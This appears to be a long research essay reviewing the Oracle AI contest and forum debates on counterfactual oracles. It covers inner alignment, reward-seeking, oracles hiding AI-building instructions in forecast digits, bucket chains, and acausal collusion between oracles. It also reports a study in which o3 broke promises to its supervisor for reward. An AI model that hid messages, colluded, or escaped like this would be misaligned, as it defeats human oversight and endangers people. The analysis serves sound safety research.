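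Suppose one model tries to minimize its loss in the current episode, while another tries to minimize its total loss over all future episodes. During 500 training episodes, neither finds a way to affect later questions, and both make equally accurate forecasts, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. If people later use the second model and it finds a way to get easier questions, it will behave very differently from the first. We can use the contest's reward formula to work out what the first model would do, but not to show that training would produce that model.

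Wei Dai asked whether this was an argument against the contest itself, since Armstrong had asked people to reason from the assumption that the oracles were motivated only to do well in the current episode. Christiano said that it was an objection to reasoning from incentives, though a stronger one when incentives differ from what a plausible objective would select. He suggested starting from the usual method, in which developers choose the model that would have best predicted the existing data, but applying it only to data from erased episodes.

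He also suspected that people might not need erasures at all. Developers normally collect data first and then choose the model that fits it best. The data may reflect predictions made by earlier models, but a candidate model can't score better by changing the world, because its own predictions had no effect on those data. Christiano accepted that repeating this process leads to a fixed point, as with the company forecast that drifted from 6 to 10.5, but asked why that was bad. It is bad for someone who wants to know the company's underlying profit, but Christiano was more concerned with avoiding powerful optimization that works against people, and a slow drift towards a wrong number doesn't require any.

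Armstrong left the disagreement open for entrants. When Wei Dai asked whether training had given the oracle its intended goal, Armstrong replied, "Assume either way, depending on what your suggestion is for." So an entrant could submit a question that was safe only if the oracle had exactly the intended goal. That was probably necessary to get many entries, but it meant that the contest compared questions whose safety depended on very different assumptions.

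### An oracle as supervised learning

Ten days after the deadline, Wei Dai described the design as a form of supervised learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In his account, an erasure means that people have selected the current episode as a training example. The oracle must not be able to influence the source of the correct answer, so people hide its prediction until they have recorded the real outcome.

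The system also keeps learning while people use it. If a forecaster's training stops with data from 2018 and the economy changes in 2019, its forecasts will get worse. A counterfactual oracle that answers 1,000 questions a month, with 1% of the answers erased, receives ten new examples a month and can adapt. Wei Dai warned that until it adapted, it might perform very badly, possibly in a harmful way.

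He took the reason for random selection from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. People wait until the system has answered before deciding whether the answer will count as training. If the system can't predict that decision, it can't behave well in training and differently in use. This is a stronger safeguard than testing a system beforehand, when it might recognize the test. But it protects only against behaviour that the score penalizes, and a system could include the same harmless-looking message in both training and use.

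Wei Dai first argued that the oracle couldn't cheat if the scoring program only measured the distance between two answers. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might hack. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to do this, and that the problem was one of inner alignment.

The exchange changed Wei Dai's mind. He distinguished between a model that tries to minimize the real distance between its prediction and the outcome and one that tries to minimize the number the scoring program reports. The two behave identically until the second gets a chance to alter the number. Even the first might escape and change the outcome to match its prediction. People would need a model that minimizes the real distance while acting as though it could not influence the outcome, even if it could. He called this "a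 rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce one.

He also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper was wrong or misleading to call the two designs safe and useful. One of his reasons is directly relevant to "Superintelligent Agents". If an oracle can only approximate how people behave, it might predict the decisions of a human-like agent whose values no human has.

Using several oracles complicates the comparison with supervised learning. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagined separate groups building counterfactual oracles to predict the stock market. When an erasure hides one group's forecast, traders can still read the others', which has the same effect as asking a second oracle. To prevent this, the groups would have to use the same random device, so that all their forecasts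 were erased together.

### Learning from rare scores

Michaël Trazzi raised related problems in a separate LessWrong post about the counterfactual design. An oracle that learns by trial and error will try many answers before it has received many scores, and it might stumble on a message that persuades people to release it. One commenter replied that the chance of finding such a message at random was close to zero. That estimate seems right for long messages, but it doesn't apply to an oracle that already writes fluently and has learned from human text how persuasion works.

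Zero is the best possible score under squared error, so the reward of zero when there is no erasure can also mislead a learner that treats it as a real score. Suppose the oracle has tried a sensible forecast in an episode with an erasure, where it was off by 1, and a wild forecast only in episodes without an erasure. Their recorded scores are −1 and 0, so the wild forecast looks better. A simple remedy from the discussion is to skip the learning step whenever there is no erasure.

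Trazzi thought the design's biggest assumption was that the oracle cares only about its current reward. After people shut the oracle down, they will probably ask an almost identical version a similar question. An oracle that wanted later versions to succeed would still have a reason to escape.

### Learning methods that reward foresight

The commenter Ofer gave Wei Dai an example of a training method that could produce such an oracle even though the method evaluates only one episode at a time. It replaces a model with a random model if the first one fails an episode, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

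Suppose an ordinary model fails one episode in ten, while a model that secretly makes later episodes easier fails one in a thousand. The ordinary model lasts ten episodes on average, and the manipulative one lasts 1,000. Even if the method generates ordinary models 50 times as often, a manipulative model will be in use about two-thirds of the time. The method never rewards foresight directly, but models that have it stay in use longer.

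Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should work differently, because it moves a model away from any behaviour that increases the current loss in exchange for a lower loss later. Christiano said that most common algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on good performance within each episode. Ofer then agreed that the argument didn't apply to gradient descent, though it might still apply to methods that imitate evolution.

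evhub was less reassured. A model that plans ahead within an episode may not treat the end of the episode as a boundary, especially if it works in the real world and its actions have later effects. Planning without a boundary might be the simpler habit to learn. Wei Dai suggested that an oracle which gives a single answer needn't plan over several steps at all, which would remove much of this pressure. He concluded that there were so many ways for inner alignment to fail that people should try to solve it in general instead of blocking each failure separately.

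### Asking an oracle to vouch for an oracle

Some entrants wanted to use an oracle to check that its own goal was the right one. One proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle for a proof, which a proof checker would accept, that it was trying to maximize the objective people had given it. If it couldn't provide one, people would not let it influence the world.

An oracle with a hidden goal would try as hard as an honest one to pass this test, but a sound checker would reject a false proof. It is difficult to write down what the oracle has to prove, because nobody has an accepted formal definition of what it means for a large neural network to be "trying" to do something. If the definition were slightly wrong, the oracle could be dangerous even though its proof was valid.

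Another entry proposed a "Meta-Oracle" that reads another oracle's code and answers 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. To test it, people would ask other oracles to write many safe and many malevolent programs, without running them, and check whether the Meta-Oracle sorted them correctly. A mismatch would show that at least one oracle was mistaken or lying, and people would discard them all.

The entrant hoped that a large enough database would raise confidence to 99.999%. About 300,000 correct answers in a row would support an error rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, but only for programs similar to those in the test. The oracle being checked may be more capable than anything in the database. The labels are also only as reliable as the oracles that wrote the programs. If those oracles put the same hidden fault in every "safe" program, the Meta-Oracle could learn to approve it.

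A simpler entry asks a counterfactual oracle to find a question that makes another oracle behave badly. After an erasure, people test the question on the second oracle in isolation and give the first oracle +1 if the question works and −1 if it doesn't. The entrant suggested using a weaker but better-tested oracle to find faults in a stronger one. Finding such a question is useful evidence of a fault, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the second oracle is safe, particularly when the oracle doing the search is the weaker of the two.

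### Reward-seeking in trained models

Experiments can now test part of what Wei Dai and Christiano were arguing about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) starts from the difficulty Wei Dai described. Whenever a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a language model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended objective. To tell them apart, the researchers use synthetic documents to change what a model believes the grader rewards, then compare its behaviour under opposite beliefs.

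In one test, the model must choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in capabilities-focused training broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can make models seek reward more as training continues.

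These results partly support the contest's reasoning. If training tends to produce models that pursue reward, then asking what a reward-seeker would do helps predict their behaviour. But Turner worried about this kind of model because it would have an incentive to hack the program that scores it. The promise test forces a choice between two behaviours and doesn't measure whether the model is indifferent to reward in later episodes, which is the property the counterfactual oracle most needs.

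Other researchers are trying to avoid reward-seeking by training a system only to predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a formal safety argument for the Predictor in a design called Scientist AI. The Predictor is trained to give the probabilities that the evidence supports, and it is never rewarded based on the effects of using its predictions. This serves the same purpose as erasure without the need to hide any answers.

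The Predictor's training data also separate facts from people's statements about them. For example, the data would record that an engineer said a flood wall would pay for itself, but leave open whether it would. The Predictor should then treat a goal expressed in a text as something to explain rather than adopt. This is closer to the kind of argument Christiano wanted, because it concerns what the training objective favours. But the argument is still theoretical. It applies to a system that approximates the ideal probabilities, and a real network could differ from them in important ways.

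People can build an agent around such a predictor, much as Wei Dai built one around a committee. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer allows the installation only if the estimates meet safety thresholds that people set in advance. "Superintelligent Agents" has no such check between the oracle's prediction and the machine. The formal argument covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor, so the safety of an agent built this way also depends on whether people choose the right thresholds.

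## Messages from a future hostile AI

A counterfactual oracle with exactly the intended goal can still be dangerous if an unfriendly AI (the thread's term for a powerful AI with goals hostile to human interests) appears before the episode ends. The user cousin_it noticed this while writing his own entry.

cousin_it's entry in *Contest* asks the oracle for a message from the future. A person commits that, if an erasure hides the oracle's answer, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message. The writer decides what to include, such as lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. cousin_it suggested sending the whole internet if the oracle's answers had no size limit.

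The message contains only what the oracle can work out beforehand, since nothing travels back in time. It might warn of a strike that is already likely, but any lottery numbers it gave would be guesses. Wei Dai thought cousin_it's entry was about as general as his own "Superintelligent Agents", because a committee can recommend showing someone a message and a message can recommend an action. They differ in that a person reads cousin_it's message before anything happens.

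At the end of the week, the writer could also ask another oracle for a message from the following week and copy it into their own, which would then include information from further in the future. In the same comment, cousin_it called this a bad idea, because an unfriendly AI at the far end of the chain could replace the messages with its own.

### Accurate forecasts of a hostile text

An unfriendly AI could take over during the week after an erasure, find the person's promise to write a message, and write the message itself. The message might be instructions for building the AI, disguised as a cure for cancer. An accurate forecast would reproduce the AI's text, and people would read it whenever the forecast was not erased.

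This can happen even if the oracle has no bad intentions. Chris_Leong's question about forum posts by another AI had raised the same danger. Wei Dai now thought it might affect many other designs, including iterated amplification and most systems that imitate people.

Asking the oracle repeatedly increases the danger. Suppose an unfriendly AI has a 1% chance of taking over in a given week, and the oracle draws its answer at random from the messages that might be written. Each answer then has a 1% chance of coming from the AI, which is no worse than the risk of living through the week once. But if people asked about that week 100 times, and the draws were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one answer came from the AI.

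cousin_it concluded that high-bandwidth oracles would probably make an unfriendly AI both likelier and earlier, and that people shouldn't use them. His $150 award in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* was for the version of the flaw that links several oracles.

### The bucket chain

Armstrong analysed that version separately, using an oracle that forecasts a number. If an unfriendly AI takes control after an erasure, it can make the outcome match the forecast exactly, or break into the oracle's box and give the oracle the maximum reward. It can choose to do this only for an oracle whose answer would have led people to start such an AI sooner.

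The oracle can include the necessary instructions with almost no loss to its expected score. Suppose it is forecasting a share price that will average $150 after an erasure, with a standard deviation of $5. Under the squared error, an honest forecast of $150 scores −25 on average. Writing a message in the digits after the fourth decimal place changes the forecast by less than $0.0001 and lowers the expected score by less than 0.00000001 points. If an AI then makes the price match the forecast, the oracle gains 25 points on average. The message therefore raises the oracle's expected score even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI will appear and do this.

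Rounding the price forecast to the nearest cent would remove any further digits. For prices below $1,000, this leaves 100,000 possible answers, or about 17 bits. Text answers, such as a research post or a treaty, can't be rounded this way.

The chain forms when the forecast periods of several oracles overlap. Suppose an unfriendly AI will appear at noon on 20 March if every oracle is honest. Three oracles start at 9 am on successive days, and each forecasts a value two days ahead.

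1. Oracle C starts on 19 March. If an erasure hides its answer, the AI appears the next day, finds the hidden answer and rewards C for any instructions it contains. C therefore includes them. If there is no erasure, people read the instructions and start an AI at noon on 19 March.
2. Oracle B starts on 18 March, and its episode ends three hours before the original AI appears. But if an erasure hides B's answer, people will probably still read C's answer the next day. The AI they start at noon on 19 March has 21 hours to reward B, so B also includes instructions.
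3. Oracle A starts on 17 March. If an erasure hides its answer, people will probably read B's answer on 18 March, and the AI they start can reward A.

| Oracle | Starts at 9 am on | Episode ends at 9 am on | When the AI that can reward it starts | When people start an AI if they read its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 19 March | 21 March | Noon on 20 March | Noon on 19 March |
| B | 18 March | 20 March | Noon on 19 March | Noon on 18 March |
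| A | 17 March | 19 March | Noon on 18 March | Noon on 17 March |

Adding more oracles does not weaken the incentive much. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being hidden by an erasure, people have a 99% chance of reading the next oracle's answer, whether that is B's after A or C's after B. A series of daily oracles could therefore make the AI arrive a year earlier. Three hours is very little time to read an answer and start a dangerous AI, but people would have months if the forecasts covered two years and the oracles were a year apart.

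Armstrong listed the conditions for a chain. The forecast periods must overlap, though they can be any length. Each AI must start early enough and be powerful enough to affect the previous oracle's outcome before that oracle's episode ends. Instructions that only make an AI possible years later don't help, because the earlier oracle optimizes only for outcomes within its own episode. The chain must also start from an unfriendly AI that would eventually appear even if every oracle were honest. A friendly AI might use a chain as well, but Armstrong was much less worried about that.

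### Paying for a gain in another world

Wei Dai added the condition that the unfriendly AI must be willing to give something up in the world where an erasure hid the answer, even though the benefit comes in the world where people read it. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose).

In the puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. But the player hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails, so they had no chance to commit beforehand, and paying now just loses them $100.

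The unfriendly AI is in the position of a player who has seen tails. Suppose rewarding the oracle takes one unit of the AI's resources, and starting a day earlier in the other world is worth ten. With a 1% chance of erasure, a policy of rewarding the oracle is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89 units. These terms are much better than Omega's because the AI gives up resources only in the rare world. However, an AI that considers only the effects of its actions from now on would see a loss of one unit and no gain, so it wouldn't reward the oracle. The oracle could foresee this and would have no reason to include the instructions.

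Philosophers and programmers disagree about whether the player should give Omega the money, so relying on every future AI to refuse would be unwise. Armstrong noted that the oracle itself can reason in the ordinary way, because it does receive the reward in the erased world.

The same condition applies when the AI writes the message that the oracle has to predict. The AI gains nothing in its own world by writing instructions for people in another one. But here the oracle only has to predict the text, not accept a bargain, which makes the danger harder to dismiss for an oracle produced by training. Training couldn't directly teach the oracle to seek a reward from an unfriendly AI, since no training episode would have contained one, but it would teach the oracle to predict texts accurately.

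Wei Dai also thought cousin_it's conclusion was "too categorical", since using such an oracle might sometimes still be the best option. For example, people facing a deadly epidemic might reasonably accept a tiny risk of a hostile message. cousin_it agreed with both points.

### Separating the forecasts

cousin_it suggested using only short forecasts and never starting an oracle during another oracle's forecast period. He saw two drawbacks. The whole world would have to cooperate, and the rule protects only the past. People today are safe from the chain only if people in the future continue to follow the rule, and those people will be tempted to use longer or overlapping forecasts to gain power.

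One of Armstrong's remedies is to score an oracle only when erasures hide its own answer and every other answer due to be published during its forecast period. In the example, B would then forecast a world where nobody reads C's answer, so no AI would start on 19 March. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of erasure, both would be hidden once in 10,000 attempts, and ten answers once in 10^20. A shared random device could hide them all 1% of the time.

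People would also need to know about every oracle, including any that a company or government was running in secret. Joint erasure may worsen another problem that cousin_it raised. The oracle would be forecasting a world where all oracles are silent. If a project to build a friendly AI relies on oracles, it will make less progress in that world, so an unfriendly AI is more likely to appear before a friendly one.

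Forecasting only a few minutes ahead would make the chain much harder to build, because an AI would have to start, seize control and reward the oracle before the time ran out. Armstrong took this as a reason to allow longer answers when the forecast period is shorter. A few minutes may be enough for a computer to check a proof, but not for researchers to write the posts in Wei Dai's prize-winning question.

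Armstrong also suggested choosing a date that no forecast period may cover. In the example, people could break the chain by not running B, because A's episode would end at 9 am on 19 March, three hours before C's answer led anyone to start an AI. If the whole world observed a break every 1 January, an AI that appeared in June could reach back no further than the start of that year. But nobody could ask a three-month question between October and December, and a single secret oracle with a long enough forecast period could reconnect the chain.

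These measures stop one oracle's answer from affecting another's score, but they don't protect Oracle C, whose forecast period includes the day the original AI appears.

### Making the bargain risky for the oracle

Armstrong next proposed shutting an oracle down, with no reward or a negative one, if an unfriendly AI seemed about to take over. To stop this, the outside AI would have to seize the shutdown system of an oracle that people had designed. Armstrong thought this might be easier to prevent than the usual worry, that a confined AI will disable its own off switch.

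He combined the proposal with a reward that falls in value over time. After an erasure, the oracle would earn points continuously for a year of forecasts, with early points worth far more than late ones. The reward would become final only at the end of the year, and shutting the oracle down before then would cancel all of it.

For example, suppose an honest oracle earns 0.9 points a day out of a possible 1, and each day's points are worth 10% less than the previous day's. Its total for the year is about 9 points. An AI that takes control after 100 days can offer to raise the remaining daily scores to 1, but this adds only 0.000027 points to the total. The oracle should refuse the offer if accepting it raises the risk of shutdown by more than about one in 340,000. If the AI took control after five days, its offer would add 0.59 points, and the oracle would accept an extra risk of up to about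 6.2%.

The calculation depends on the bargain making a shutdown more likely, which could happen if the AI approached the box only when it wanted to reward the oracle. But if people would shut the oracle down as soon as the AI appeared, whatever the oracle had answered, including the instructions would add no risk for the oracle. The record of earlier rewards is another weak point. People must be able to cancel it until the end of the year, but if the AI could change it too, it could offer the oracle a perfect score for the whole year.

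One reader of Armstrong's analysis suggested that the oracle return an error whenever an unfriendly AI appeared in its simulation of the future. People could build a physical detector for such an AI, and the oracle would check whether the simulated copy of the detector had gone off. The oracle could also look for any simulated process that was trying to influence its answer.

The second check would also catch harmless people. A doctor who types the results of a medical trial into a keyboard that the oracle has to predict is trying to influence the oracle's answer, just as the writer of cousin_it's message is. The reader suggested exempting any process that runs on neurons, but an unfriendly AI might then build a copy of itself from neurons.

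### Suspending oracles after an erasure

A simpler suggestion in the replies to cousin_it is to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an erasure hides an *N*-day forecast. In the example, if an erasure hid B's answer on 18 March, nobody would run C the next day, so C's answer could not lead anyone to start an AI in time to reward B.

Joint erasure gets the same result by scoring an oracle only when the other answers also happen to be hidden. With a suspension, a single erasure stops the other oracles from answering, and the rest of the time people can use them as often as they like.

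Longer forecasts leave the oracle suspended for more of the time. If people ask one question a day, each with a 1% chance of erasure, they get an average of about 100 days of use before each suspension. The oracle is then suspended about 2% of the time with two-day forecasts and about 47% with 90-day forecasts. If erasures happened once in 1,000 questions, the figure for 90-day forecasts would fall to about 8%. It would rise again if many groups used oracles, because an erasure for any of them would suspend them all.

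People could pay for the suspensions with erasure insurance, which also came up in the discussion of "Pre-crime". If a suspension would cost an oracle's customers $1 million, insuring against a 1% chance of erasure would cost about $10,000 a question before the insurer's profit. The money also makes the commitment to wait more believable, which matters because the oracle forecasts what people will actually do.

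cousin_it at first objected that this left his main problem unsolved, since an unfriendly AI could still arise by itself after an erasure and send a message back. The other commenter agreed that a single step was a fair concern but pointed out that the chain needed several. cousin_it then accepted the remedy in *Contest*, calling it "a big improvement".

The commenter also wondered whether people could gain enough power after an erasure to halt research into powerful AI completely, which would deal with the single step too. A payout of $100 billion might buy a lot of influence, and if erasures happened once in a million questions, insuring it would cost about $100,000 a question. But people would have to use the money quickly enough, and the oracle would then forecast a world where AI research had stopped, which would be a poor guide to the next advances in AI.

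### Reading 100 messages without trusting any of them

Another entrant accepted that some messages would come from an unfriendly AI and tried to limit the harm they could do. As in cousin_it's entry, people would write a message to the past after an erasure. But the oracle would give a probability for every possible message, and a program would draw 100 messages at random. People would ask a question about the whole collection without reading any of the messages, and the program would add random noise to the answer.

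The method comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data. A hospital might add noise to a count of patients with a disease so that changing one patient's record hardly affects the probability of any published number. The entrant used the same technique to protect against hostile messages.

Suppose ten of the 100 messages come from unfriendly AIs that cooperate with each other, and changing one message can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 1.01. The ten messages can then multiply that probability by at most 1.01^10, or about 1.105. If a dangerous answer had a 1% chance without them, they could raise it to only about 1.1%. Someone who instead read one message at random would have a 10% chance of reading one of theirs.

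The entrant's example question was how many messages a simple text-processing program would classify as panicked. With the 1% limit, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 140, which would obscure a count that can only be between 0 and 100. Letting the ten hostile messages double an answer's probability, which the entrant described as one bit of influence, would reduce the standard deviation to about 20. People could then usually tell 90 panicked messages from ten, but not 55 from 45. Drawing more messages wouldn't help if a tenth of them were still hostile, because the noise would have to grow in proportion.

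Wei Dai objected that this ruled out many of the most desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle, including all of his own entries. A research post is useful because of its exact words, and noise would destroy them. He didn't think a count of panicked messages would be very useful, although it could serve as an alarm.

The entrant replied that the method works for any question if people can measure how far apart two answers are. The program starts from a default answer and makes each alternative 1% less likely for every step away from it. The full list of messages would still be unreadable, because there are so many possible lists that the noise would scramble them completely. A better use might be to have people send back share prices and calculate a trading strategy that would be profitable even if some of the prices were fake.

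The entrant saw a problem with this too, because the market would reward traders for taking the danger less seriously. Those who assumed that fewer messages were hostile could add less noise and make more money.

### Whether a chain can create an unfriendly AI

Armstrong thought the best protection was to make sure that no unfriendly AI would appear. He argued that a bucket chain can make such an AI appear earlier but can't create one, because the chain's first link has to exist even when every oracle is honest.

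Bringing an AI's arrival forward can still determine whether people get a friendly or an unfriendly one. Suppose researchers have a 70% chance of building a friendly AI first and a 30% chance of building an unfriendly one, and only the unfriendly one would reward oracles in another world. The chain then helps the unfriendly AI, the less likely outcome, arrive before the friendly one is ready. Armstrong recognised this exception. Repeated questions can have a similar effect, as in the example where 100 draws raised a 1% danger to 63%.

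According to cousin_it, the low-bandwidth oracle has a milder form of the problem. If an unfriendly AI is about to appear and the oracle has to recommend an action, as in "Consequentialist", it may reject the action that would stop the AI, expecting the AI to give it the maximum reward after winning. The oracle can't supply a design for the AI, and it can choose only from actions that people have listed. But the help and the reward happen in the same world, so the AI only has to reward an oracle that has already helped it, rather than reward a gain in a world it will never see.

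A commenter began to doubt Armstrong's claim that a chain can't create an unfriendly AI. Two oracles running at the same time, with independent erasures, might cooperate to create an AI that rewarded them both. Armstrong added a warning about this to his analysis and explained the problem in a follow-up post.

### Deals between oracles

Oracles could make such a deal without communicating. If each can work out how the other makes decisions, each may further the other's goals because it predicts that the other will do the same. Decision theorists call this acausal trade. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes causal oracles, which consider only what their predictions cause, from acausal ones, which can take part in these deals.

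In the deal between two counterfactual oracles, each hides a design for an unfriendly AI in its answer. If the first oracle's answer is erased but people read the second's, they build an AI that rewards the first oracle, and vice versa. Each oracle helps the other in a world that doesn't affect its own score.

Let ε be the chance that an erasure hides the second oracle's answer. Suppose including the design costs the first oracle L points if both answers are hidden, and gains it G points if people read the second oracle's design. After an erasure of its own answer, the first oracle benefits from the deal when

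(1 − ε) × G > ε × L

With ε = 1%, the gain only has to be slightly more than 1% of the possible loss. Rare erasures, which make an oracle more convenient to use, therefore also make the deal more attractive.

Armstrong argued that two causal oracles wouldn't make this deal, because neither can cause the other to include a design. But a causal oracle might cooperate with an acausal one. If the acausal oracle has committed itself to including a design, the causal one gets a higher score by doing the same. Making one's own oracle causal is therefore not enough if other people may have built acausal ones.

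A commenter described a case without bargaining. One oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. Both forecasts happen to encode the same unfriendly AI. In the first oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast and build the AI, which manipulates share prices until they encode its design. The second oracle's simulation works the same way, so both forecasts are accurate.

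This example proves that such a pair of forecasts is possible, but not that two oracles would arrive at it. In the earlier company example, each correction moved the forecast closer to the self-confirming value. Corrections wouldn't do that here, because a few digits of a design don't produce an AI that can make the other digits come true.

Armstrong's remedy was an oracle that reasons in two stages. It first assumes that every copy or simulation of itself will give a default answer, such as a blank, and works out how the rest of the world will respond. It then chooses its own best answer as if that response were fixed. The second oracle gains nothing by offering a design in exchange for a blank, so it answers honestly. The first oracle then does best by answering honestly too.

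The second oracle could try to defeat this by appearing to include a design no matter what happened, or its makers could have built it to do so. Armstrong's oracle would have to recognise the trick and ignore it. Because it loses by refusing deals, Armstrong's oracle would also have a reason to replace itself with a successor that could make them. People would therefore have to prevent both training and the oracle itself from removing the two-stage rule.

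The oracle must also know whether it is the real oracle or a simulation inside a distant superintelligence. If it is unsure, it may choose the answer that works best for all its copies, which makes deals possible again. Armstrong suggested designing it to assign zero probability to being in such a simulation. A commenter objected that people can't simply tell a trained model to do this, because the superintelligence could include the same instruction in its simulation.

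Low-bandwidth oracles are harder to protect because their reward depends on what happens in the world where people read their answers. If they run one after another and can see the earlier answers, each can add a small piece of a design for an AI that will reward them all. At five bits each, 1,600 oracles could write 1,000 characters. Even causal oracles would do this if the AI could reward each oracle before that oracle's episode ended. Armstrong thought that if all the oracles answered at once, causal oracles and those using his two-stage rule would be safe.

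One contest entry proposed testing whether oracles make such deals. The entrant was extremely sceptical of acausal trade and wanted experimental evidence. Two isolated low-bandwidth oracles would play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each oracle would know its own design and its opponent's. If both cooperated, that would be a clear warning. If two oracles with different designs defected, people would still need to test two copies of the same design, which could predict each other more easily.
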